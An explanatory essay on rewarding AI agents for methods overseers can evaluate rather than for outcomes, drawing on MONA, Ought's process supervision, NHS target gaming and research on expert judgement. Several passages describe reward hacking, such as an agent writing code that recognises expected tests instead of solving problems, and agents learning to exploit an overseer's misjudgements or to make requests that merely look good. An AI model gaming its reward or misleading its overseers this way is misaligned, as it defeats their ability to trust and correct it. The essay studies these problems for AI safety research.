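# Overseer Competence as a Reason to Reward Methods People Can Evaluate

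## The argument for approving methods instead of rewarding results

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Over many rounds, the agent settles on behaviour that earns a high total reward, including rewards that arrive long after the actions that caused them. Someone has to decide what earns reward, but nobody has to show the agent how to do the task, because training finds behaviour that scores well.

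An optimizer's search can find solutions that no person would have thought of. It can also find ways of scoring well that the people who wrote the score would have rejected. AI safety researchers often respond by writing better scores or trying to catch bad behaviour sooner. Some instead propose rewarding the agent for using methods that people can judge in advance, rather than for results reached by any route. They argue that people can judge a method they understand, but can't foresee everything an unfamiliar strategy will do.

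### A hospital that wants shorter waits

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten waiting times in its emergency department. The agent draws up rosters, assigns beds and decides the order in which things happen. Its reward depends on the share of patients whom the hospital's computer records as leaving the department within four hours of arriving. That share is the *outcome specification*, the measurable statement of the result the agent is rewarded for. The *overseer* is whoever decides what the agent is rewarded for. It may be one person, a committee, or a person assisted by software. Here it is the hospital's medical director and her staff.

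The specification is *incomplete*, meaning that it leaves out something the overseer cares about. It leaves out whether patients get the right treatment, what happens on the other wards, and whether the computer's record is true. A strategy's *side effects* are the effects that the overseer cares about but the specification does not count.

The agent might put more triage staff (the nurses who sort patients by urgency) on duty at peak hours. This is a *familiar method*, because hospitals have done it often enough to have a record of what it costs and what it achieves. Or the agent might discover that the clock starts when a clerk registers the patient, and that registering people later shortens every recorded wait without anyone seeing a doctor sooner. That would be a *novel strategy*, one that optimization finds and the overseer did not anticipate. A medical director who looks only at the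 four-hour figure sees improvement in both cases. The *observed reward*, the score that the training signal gives, has gone up, but the *true value*, how good the behaviour is by everything she cares about, may have gone down. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the standard name for this, reward hacking, which means that the agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would not want if the designer understood it.

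English hospitals and ambulance services did much the same thing two decades ago with no AI involved, as Bevan and Hood document in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001 the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the kind of body that runs public hospitals or ambulances. Bevan and Hood call this practice "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). Managers who did badly on the measured targets were more likely to lose their jobs. One target limited patients' time in the emergency department to four hours. On paper, the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments.

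Some hospitals met the target by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because the wait outside did not count. Ambulances in the queue could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood point to a press report of a death after such a delay. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within twelve hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Hospitals also cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when the government was measuring. Adding staff is the familiar method from the example, but doing so only during that period is a way of gaming the measurement, so the name of a method is not enough to tell whether using it is honest.

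Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of the ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes, and it was unclear across the service when the clock was supposed to start. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, an eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients, probably more, lost their sight over two years.

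Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically and gaming came to light through scattered inquiries and anecdotes. By 2004/05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. That may still have been an improvement, since an earlier survey had put the share at 69 per cent. England also did better than the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. LSE, the university where Bevan works, approvingly quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins's conclusion that English waits "duly fell, sharply and steadily".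 The targets probably did shorten waits, but they also caused harm that could not be seen in the target figures.

Someone who rewards an agent for its results is in the same position as the ministry. When a trust reported that it had met its targets, Bevan and Hood argue, the ministry could not tell which of four things had happened. The trust might have done well overall, done well on what the targets covered by neglecting what they did not, met the target while defeating its purpose, or missed the target and falsified the data. Patients' main protection was the conscience of the staff, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the targets weakened it, because managers who played fair learned that this put them at a disadvantage. A reward that counts only recorded waits gives an agent no scruples, so any it has come from some other part of its training.

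### What to achieve, and how

The usual rule in reinforcement learning is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In chess, the standard example, a designer who rewards capturing pieces because it tends to help may end up with a program that captures pieces and loses games. Rewarding only the win avoids this. It also means the designer doesn't have to know how to win, which matters a great deal when the agent may become the better player.

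The rule applies only if the reward expresses what the designer wants. In chess it does, because the rules define winning and nobody cares about anything else on the board. Farquhar and colleagues contrast such games with open-ended work, like holding a conversation or operating a computer, where it is hard to write a reward that matches the intention. Running an emergency department is also open-ended. The safety argument is an objection to the rule only where the reward doesn't match the intention, so it doesn't apply to chess.

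AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in his proposal for "approval-directed agents", which Farquhar and colleagues date to 2014 and say has a similar aim to their own. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular human would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It considers consequences only to the extent that the human would expect them. To reward results safely, an overseer would need to assess everything that follows from them, but to rate an action, the overseer only needs to judge whether it is a good idea. Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder, because a careless overseer would get a half-hearted agent, while a badly chosen goal might produce one that works against its owner. The approach limits what the agent can do, since an action has to look good to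 both the agent and the human before the agent takes it.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun took the idea further in 2022 at Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine learning systems on a spectrum. People build the systems at one end out of steps they understand, and check the reasoning at each step. Training optimizes the systems at the other end as a whole, and people check only the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun use the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Another example, a business adviser, is closer to the hospital case. One version of the adviser learns whatever decisions bring the best returns, while the other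 learns decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.

They claim almost no originality and give most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and to the researcher Jonathan Uesato. But they are explicit about side effects, which are the argument's main support. They observe that nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them". Designers therefore use proxies that do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good, and a capable enough optimizer will exploit the difference. Ought's second reason for supervising process is that the results of some tasks, such as forecasts over several decades, arrive too late to train on. This reason concerns usefulness, and the safety argument does not depend on it.

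Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small test environments. Training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a reward several steps later. The overseer provides the foresight, by including in each step's reward a judgement of how useful the step will be later. This is *advance approval*, a judgement of an action made before anyone sees its results. The alternative is *hindsight evaluation*, in which the action is judged after its results, real or simulated, are seen.

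Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on oversight tries to widen the spotlight by giving people better tools for telling good behaviour from bad, while MONA keeps the agent inside it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer MONA's approach partly because the common remedy for reward hacking, noticing bad behaviour and then correcting the reward, doesn't address behaviour that nobody notices.

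### The four premises

In the argument, *evaluable means* are methods whose usefulness and side effects the overseer can judge reliably before the agent carries them out. The premises are these:

1. The outcome specification is incomplete.
2. The overseer judges evaluable means reliably.
3. The overseer cannot foresee the side effects of novel strategies.
4. The expected harm avoided by doing without novel strategies exceeds the benefit given up.

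The conclusion is that the overseer should reward the agent only for evaluable means.

For any strategy s, let R(s) be the observed reward and V(s) the true value, on the same scale. Let U(s) be whatever the reward misses, so V(s) = R(s) + U(s). Ordinary training searches for the strategy with the highest R(s).

Premise 1 introduces U, and omitting U does harm only if it varies between strategies. If U were the same for every strategy, the one with the highest R would also have the highest V, and the overseer could safely reward results. In the emergency department, U varies a lot. It is low for late registration, which improves the record without shortening anyone's wait.

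Premise 2 is true by definition if read literally, because a method counts as evaluable only if the overseer can judge it reliably. Its substantive claim is that such methods exist, that there are enough of them to do the job tolerably well, and that the overseer can tell which ones they are. Otherwise, following the conclusion would leave the agent with nothing to do, or let it earn approval from an overseer who only thinks she understands what she is approving.

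Premise 3 rules out an easier solution. If the medical director could work out U for any strategy the agent proposed, she could let it search freely and veto the bad strategies one at a time. Late registration doesn't test this premise well, because she would reject it as soon as someone described it plainly. A plan made up of forty small changes to the order of scans, bed moves and discharges is harder to judge, because each change looks harmless. Premise 3 matters only if premise 1 holds. In Go, an overseer may not know what a move is for, but this does no harm because winning is all anyone wants from the move.

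Premise 4 brings in the price. Call the approved method m and the strategy that ordinary training would find n. Then

V(m) − V(n) = [U(m) − U(n)] − [R(n) − R(m)].

The first bracket is the harm avoided and the second is the score given up. Suppose better staffing raises the share of patients out within four hours from 80 to 88 per cent, while the discovered strategy raises it to 97. The restriction gives up nine points, so it is worthwhile only if the discovered strategy does more than nine points' worth of extra damage that the reward doesn't measure. Under premise 3, the overseer can't work out that damage for any particular strategy, so premise 4 has to be a claim about expected values over the kinds of strategy that training is likely to find. The argument needs premise 4 to justify a policy, because someone who accepts that specifications are incomplete and that novel strategies are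 opaque may still decide to risk using such strategies when little is at stake.

Supporters of the argument accept that approving methods can mean giving up some performance. Ought concedes that training a system as a whole can almost always do better on any single measure, and that systems built from understandable parts lost out to it in computer vision and language processing. Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent under MONA to avoid harmful strategies but also miss some excellent ones, including anything like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played and Go experts first took for a blunder. They developed MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, when they expected that people could no longer count on detecting reward hacking or correcting it in time. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

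## What makes a method possible to evaluate

Much of the argument depends on how broadly "evaluable" is defined. If it covers only what the medical director could have done herself, the agent will be safe but not very useful. A definition that covers whatever she feels comfortable approving will allow late registration as soon as someone gives it a better-sounding name.

### A more exact definition

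Let J(m) be the overseer's judgement of a method m before the agent carries it out, on the same scale as the true value V(m). The method is evaluable if J(m) is very likely to be close to V(m). Since V(m) = R(m) + U(m), the overseer has to be right about both the score, R(m), and everything the score leaves out, U(m). The acceptable error depends on the stakes. It is much smaller when the agent is deciding who sees a doctor first than when it is deciding where to put the chairs.

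Whether a method can be evaluated also depends on who is judging it and how much help and time they have. A committee that includes a cardiologist and has a week to think may be able to evaluate a plan for moving heart patients between wards, but a duty manager with ten minutes may not.

The definition is more demanding than it looks, because training shapes which methods an agent proposes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) counts a verifier as good only if it is accurate, takes few resources to run and is robust under optimization, meaning that a system trained against it can't systematically win its approval for false claims. A director who correctly judges 95 of every 100 ordinary roster changes may still judge the agent's poorly, because training favours whichever changes she overrates.

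If the overseer rejects a good method, the hospital loses some performance, but if she approves a bad one, patients may be harmed. So safety requires that the methods she approves be about as good as she thinks they are. She can reject any method she can't evaluate, even if some of them are good.

### Familiar, legible and reproducible methods

A long record usually helps people judge a method, but it doesn't show outcomes that nobody recorded, so a familiar method can still be hard to evaluate. Suppose hospitals have for years sent patients home earlier in the day to free beds, and have recorded how many beds this freed but not how many patients came back within a month. The director can predict how many beds the method will free, but not the harm to patients. A familiar method may also work differently in new conditions, for example after a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department.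 People can also evaluate some methods that have no track record, like the space telescope in Ought's example.

A method is *legible* if the overseer can read its steps. Suppose the agent proposes a website that shows the current wait at every emergency department in the city. The plan fits in a sentence, but nobody can say in advance what it will do. Patients might spread out evenly, or they might all go to whichever hospital has the shortest wait and then all go to the next one. Some people with chest pain might see a six-hour wait and stay at home. The opposite case is a nursing roster that comes out of a calculation nobody can follow. Because the director knows what rosters do, she can still check it against the rules on rest and staffing.

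A method is *reproducible* if the overseer could carry it out herself. She could order the website with one phone call without learning anything about where the patients will go. She can't perform a hip replacement, but she can judge a proposal to schedule more of them on Saturdays. Any plan for overseeing systems more capable than people requires that overseers can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires oversight to stay reliable when the overseer can't reproduce the reasoning she is assessing. It also warns that checking each statement isn't enough, because the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it.

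### Two standards of approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. Under the strictest, she imagines taking over from the agent right after the action and finishing the task herself, and approves the action to the extent that it would help her. Under a looser standard, she imagines the agent carrying on and estimates how useful the action will be, without seeing what the agent does next.

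Suppose a club chess player is grading a grandmaster's moves. Under the strict standard, she asks whether she would like to take over the position, so she marks down a sacrifice that wins only with perfect play. Under the looser standard, she asks whether the grandmaster is now more likely to win, and she can approve the sacrifice if she sees its purpose. In the hospital, the agent might begin by forecasting hourly arrivals for each type of injury, in far more detail than any person could use. This forecast gets little reward under the strict standard because it wouldn't help the medical director draw up a roster by hand. Under the looser standard, she can approve it because she understands why it would be useful to a system that can handle so much detail.

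An agent held to the strict standard can still outperform the overseer. If her predictions are accurate, an agent that always takes the action that would leave her best placed will do at least as well as she would have done alone, by the policy improvement theorem from reinforcement learning. Still, Farquhar and colleagues think the strict standard is probably too conservative, because the overseer can't approve any part of a plan unless she could complete all of it herself. They expect the looser standard to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

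The argument for the looser standard is that evaluating plans is easier than generating and executing them. But this standard also requires the overseer to predict what the agent will do later, while the strict standard only requires her to predict her own behavior.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the same assumption as one of his reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He called it "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including AI safety research. In the online discussion of MONA (Farquhar et al.), its senior author, Rohin Shah, relies on a weaker version. He argues that evaluation is often easier than generation or takes fewer resources, so training can produce an agent more capable than its overseer. The agent comes up with actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of but can recognise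 as good.

The usual argument for the assumption is that finding a solution takes more searching than checking one. Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers against the constraints, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly tell whether it works. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the more general point that anyone who can test solutions can also find them, perhaps very slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra difficulty of finding a solution is therefore the work of searching for it. Whether that search can always be avoided is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

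*Hard2Verify* (2025) adds experimental support. Three AI models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, except on a few problems.

Sudoku makes checking look easier than it often is, though. P versus NP is about problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition, and many problems aren't like that. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. The claim that a plan has no serious side effects is also hard to check, because it concerns everything that might happen. Even the website is only partly easy to check, since a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

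The overseer can solve part of this problem by rejecting work she can't evaluate. If a programmer gives her a program she can't follow, she can ask for a simpler one. She can also get assistants to look for faults, since a fault is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. But confirming faults one at a time never quite shows that none are left, and the agent gets less done when she sends more work back.

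Looking for side effects also requires thinking of what they might be. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that checking is typically easier than solving, but finds that language models leave gaps without flagging them when they try to list in advance everything that should count as an acceptable answer. Writing such a list requires recalling answers, not just recognizing them. Similarly, the medical director can probably judge whether a delayed drug round would be bad, but she has to think of that possibility first.

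Other recent work suggests that the advantage of checking over generating varies by task and can disappear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust advantage when language models deal with facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to the data, and it cites earlier work by West and colleagues on tasks where models generate better than they verify. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checking has become the harder problem, because people never specify their intentions fully and training widens the gap between what they intended and what their tests measure. Tools help, but according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), someone still has to operate them, interpret the output and trust that they work, and this gets harder as the work gets longer. Automatic proof checkers avoid much of this difficulty when someone can state the task formally,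 but nobody has done that for a task like running an emergency department well.

An imperfect judge may still be worth having. Suppose an agent offers N plans whose true values follow a bell curve, and the overseer's ratings have a correlation of ρ with those values (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). *Proof-Carrying Cognition* shows that choosing her favourite improves the expected true value by

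ρ × E[max_N],

where E[max_N] is how far above average, in standard deviations, the best of N plans typically is. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a judge with ρ = 0.5 got 50.2 per cent of the gain that a perfect judge would have got. This works if her errors are random. It fails if the agent learns what she overrates. The same paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimization against a fixed, learned judge kept raising the judge's score, while the true quality rose for a time and then fell.

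Even if everyone found judging work easier than doing it, a person might still be unable to judge the work of something much more capable. Most patients would find it easier to assess a surgical plan than to devise one, but they would still assess it badly. The Hard2Verify result has a similar limit, because each model checked its own work, and the steps were simply right or wrong, with no side effects to miss. The assumption that judging is easier than doing is still a reason to expect the looser standard to let in more methods than the strict one, but we can't infer from it how many more, or whether they include the ones the hospital needs.

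### How much to judge at once

The overseer can judge a single instruction, a month's work or anything in between. Farquhar and colleagues assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and can do less damage. Early actions in a sequence may also create situations people have never seen before. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step the overseer can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm on its own.

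Suppose the medical director approves the plan's forty small changes to scans, bed moves and discharges one at a time. Some harms add up across the changes. If each change delays the nurses' drug round by a minute and a half, she wouldn't object to any of them, but together they delay it by an hour.

Other harms come from combinations of changes. Suppose change 12 moves discharges to before nine in the morning, which frees beds, and change 27 moves the pharmacist's round to the afternoon, which suits the wards. Together they send patients home without their medicines. At five minutes each, the director can judge all forty changes in an afternoon. But forty changes make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the pairs alone would take her 65 hours at the same rate.

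MONA removes one cause of harmful combinations, because the agent gains nothing by proposing change 12 to set up change 27. The two changes could still combine harmfully by accident, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that each step towards a serious harm might be the one that looks best to people.

The agent could instead submit all forty changes as a ninety-page plan. The director would then have both change 12 and change 27 in front of her, but she would have to notice the connection. Because she would be approving the whole document, training would favour plans that read well, including any whose faults are hard to find. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example from their coding environment, where an agent can cheat within a single step by writing a program that recognises each expected test and returns the right answer without solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this, but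 they argue that cheating within one step is often easier to catch, which is true only if the steps are small enough.

Smaller steps aren't always easier to judge, though. Suppose a patient is waiting for a blood test, and the agent moves them to an observation ward, where the four-hour clock stops. Each move like this looks sensible by itself, so the director could approve thirty a day without noticing that the ward was filling up with people whom no doctor there had agreed to look after. If the agent proposed a rule of moving anyone who is waiting for a test, she would immediately ask how many people that meant.

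Ought sees the fundamental problem as breaking long tasks into short ones that are "independently meaningful". In one of its examples, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help reviews the research by asking whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its subjects were similar to the person asking. People can check these answers without knowing how the review will turn out. By this test, a rule for using the observation ward is a better unit to evaluate than one patient's move or the ninety-page plan.

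### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an agent could achieve anything significant under this kind of supervision, however carefully people chose the steps. This is his main objection to the idea, which he wrote about a couple of years before MONA appeared. Shah has confirmed that it is the same idea. Byrnes accepts that it would stop training from accidentally rewarding an agent for small grabs at power that nobody notices. He bases his objection on his own expectations about future AI, and allows that it might not apply to systems built on language models.

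In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature it uses to temper the steel. This might be an excellent question, but the auditor (his word for the overseer) hasn't been working on the design and lacks the knowledge and intuitions the agent has built up. To find out whether the question is worth asking, she might have to redo much of the project.

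Training under this scheme rewards the agent for proposals that look good in an audit, whether or not they get the aeroplane built. So Byrnes argues that the auditor must be able to pick out a useful proposal from a thousand or a million others that look much the same, not just recognise one when she sees it. The useful proposal may be the only one that moves the project forward.

Byrnes sees a further difficulty with requests for information. Suppose an agent designing a laser sensor for cars says it is unsure about a legal limit on laser pulses and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may really be unsure, or it may already have the answer and be making a request that auditors tend to like. The auditor can ask whether she would be unsure herself, but she and the agent know different things. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to ask for information that looks useful to her,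 which may not be the information it needs.

Nobody in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' work answers these objections point by point. Shah does answer a commenter's related worry that the agent would learn actions that please the overseer but achieve nothing. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table, and a careless overseer approves a click on the menu. She can see what the agent has done so far, so she should next approve going back, and then clicking the link to book. Shah expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He would also show the overseer the immediate result of each action, and let a single step include perhaps a hundred clicks.

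One of Shah's co-authors suggests having AI systems debate which of two next steps is better until a human rater can decide. The rater would mark down a leap she couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several steps that each made sense. The co-author thinks this would probably work for agents that aren't superhuman, as long as their written reasoning stays under a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond that, the rater might become too confused to give meaningful feedback.

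Shah's reply works best for mistakes that are easy to see. Opening the wrong page in a browser is an obvious mistake and easy to undo. But if the agent asks the bolt supplier a pointless question, the auditor may never realize it was pointless, so she has nothing to correct at the next step. The project's history gives her the facts, which are all she needs for a restaurant booking. For an aircraft design two years in progress, understanding that history might mean redoing much of the work, as Byrnes feared.

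The thousand similar proposals are less of a problem if they vary by degree in how good they are. Suppose the auditor's ratings have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true value. By the formula above, choosing the proposal she rates highest still gains about 0.65 of a standard deviation, compared with about 3.2 for a perfect judge. The project would still make progress, though slowly, provided that the agent hasn't learned to exploit her errors. If only one proposal in the thousand does any good, Byrnes is right, and the auditor will rarely find it.

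The strict standard answers part of the objection about information. The auditor can ignore what the agent reports about its own uncertainty and ask whether she would want the answer to its question if she had to finish the job. If she already has the answer, she can give it to the agent. But she can't judge a question well if it comes from a line of thought she hasn't followed, and on a difficult project those may be some of the most useful questions.

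In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes still rules out MONA, mainly because it would reduce capability. A commenter there doesn't think MONA is certain to fail, but expects many of the most valuable tasks to depend on long memory, with training that rewards results a year or even ten years later. The commenter has come to doubt that many of these tasks break down easily into smaller pieces. Tasks that don't may have no step that is both small enough for an overseer to judge and meaningful by itself.

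## How well people judge familiar methods

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes only steps of a sensible size that hospitals have taken for years. Premise 2 still requires the medical director to be right about what those steps will do, including their side effects. Whether her experience enables her to do that depends on what it included and what she learned afterwards about the results.

### When experience turns into skill

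In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough to offer cues about what will happen, and if the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They disagreed less than they had expected, though Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure and Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he felt just as sure after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

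Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because prices already reflect any useful public information. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

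Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but slower judgments also depend on experience. When a director spends a week reviewing a plan with a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet starts from her beliefs about what happens when a ward is short of staff, which she learned from experience. Klein's fire commanders also did something close to advance approval. They usually considered a single option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. This worked because they had more than a decade of fires to draw on.

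An emergency department is fairly regular. More people arrive at some hours than at others, extra triage nurses shorten the queue, and Kahneman and Klein put medicine among the environments with fairly good cues. The director's feedback is more of a problem, because she sees the waiting times the next morning but hears about a patient sent home too early only if the patient returns to the same hospital, perhaps weeks later. She could become very good at predicting R, the score, while learning little about U, everything the score leaves out.

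Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe that most professionals have it. They also warn that people can't reliably tell from their own confidence whether a judgement is sound. This is a problem for the argument because premise 2 requires the director to know which methods she can evaluate. Rather than rely on how sure she feels, she would have to check how often she has seen the results of similar decisions, and whether those results included the harms she is worried about.

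Sometimes feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. A director could make a less obvious version of the same mistake. If she believes that patients on the observation ward are at low risk, she may approve fewer checks on them. Fewer checks will mean fewer recorded problems, which will seem to confirm her belief.

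Statistics can make up for some of this. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. So the director might do well to let a formula predict the effect of a new roster. But somebody has to choose a measurable outcome for the formula to predict, and U consists of what nobody has measured. For U, she might do better with the premortem, an exercise devised by Klein in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and spends two minutes writing down why.

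### Established treatments that didn't work

Doctors often use a treatment for years before anyone tests it in a randomised trial, which compares patients chosen at random to receive it with patients who don't. If the treatment turns out to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, researchers call the result a medical reversal.

*A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40 per cent) reversed it, 138 (38 per cent) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched more widely and dropped any apparent reversal that a systematic review contradicted. That left 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices (24 per cent). In cancer medicine, *The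 frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials (13 per cent).

None of these figures is an estimate of how much of medicine fails. Researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody already doubts, and nobody would randomise patients to test whether setting a broken leg helps. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, so some of the 396 practices were never very common.

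Still, in those hundreds of cases, trained people working in a fairly regular environment recommended something that was no better than doing less. One example is keyhole surgery for torn knee cartilage, which by one estimate more than 465,000 Americans had each year. In a trial of patients who also had arthritis, those who had surgery were no better off after six months than those who started with physical therapy. A surgeon can watch hundreds of patients recover without learning how they would have done without an operation. Likewise, when waits fall after the director changes a roster, she may not learn whether they would have fallen anyway.

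### Forecasting the effect of a text message

In some experiments, experts make the kind of judgement that advance approval requires. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the programmes from familiar parts, such as text reminders and small rewards. Forty-five per cent of the programmes increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent, and the most effective one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges who forecast the results failed to predict which programmes would do best.

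Professionals also greatly overestimated how well programmes to increase gym visits would work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports that 90 professionals from behavioural science companies expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week. The actual increase was about one visit every six weeks. Predicting no effect for every programme would have been much more accurate.

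The failure to rank the programmes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each judge saw only three programmes, so that a typical programme had forecasts from just five of the professionals. The trial itself was too small to separate most programmes from one another. Collins suspects that the judges really were poor forecasters, but thinks this experiment couldn't have shown it. In a later study of 22 text messages encouraging vaccination, where forecasters saw the full set, lay people's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the results. The predictions of the scientists who had written the messages had no correlation with them. (Bowen has the scientists overestimating the messages' average effect and Collins has them underestimating it, so the size of their error is unclear.)

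These two kinds of error affect an overseer differently. If the director overrates every method by the same amount, she will still choose the best one from a list, but she will approve too many that aren't worth using. If her ratings have no correlation with the truth, she will do no better than choosing at random. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula for an imperfect judge gives an expected gain of about 1.1 standard deviations from choosing among 22 options, compared with 1.9 for a perfect judge. That level of skill would be useful, but the experts were the group in this study that lacked it.

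Practice might help. Bowen also analysed forecasts for 126 trials by American "nudge units", teams that try to change people's behaviour with small prompts. The forecasters expected an average effect of 5.0 percentage points, but the actual average was 1.6. Those who had run more than five such trials overestimated by 1.4 points less than those who had run none, as Kahneman and Klein would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the experienced group's forecasts were 2.2 points too high. All these forecasts concerned a single measured result, and nobody asked whether the gym messages annoyed people or made them feel guilty.

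### Rewarding people for how they think

Tested guidelines might help an overseer judge methods better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tried this with 1,850 volunteers, who spent ten months forecasting world events. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the volunteers had the same training, and they were randomly assigned to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their process, or both equally.

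Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. The forecasters knew roughly how this half worked, but not which habits counted. For the other half, trained raters judged the forecasters' written reasons on how useful they were and how well they applied the training.

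Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Someone who gives 75 per cent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and how often people who read a group member's reasons then changed their own forecast.

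| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

On a question with two possible answers, a person who always gave the right one a 63 per cent chance would score 0.28, and a person who always gave it 59 per cent would score 0.33. The gap widened over the season. For individual forecasters it was smaller, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it was not significant. Another group, who were not held accountable for anything, scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a comparison group held accountable for accuracy. Chang and colleagues treat that difference with caution because the two groups were not well matched.

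Forecasters who reported following the guidelines were more accurate, whichever way Chang and colleagues scored them. But rewarding people for good process produced worse forecasts than rewarding them for being right. Forecasters couldn't easily have gamed habits that nobody had told them about, so gaming probably doesn't fully explain this. Chang and colleagues think that people can learn things from results that no guideline yet contains, and that people who have to justify their methods experiment less.

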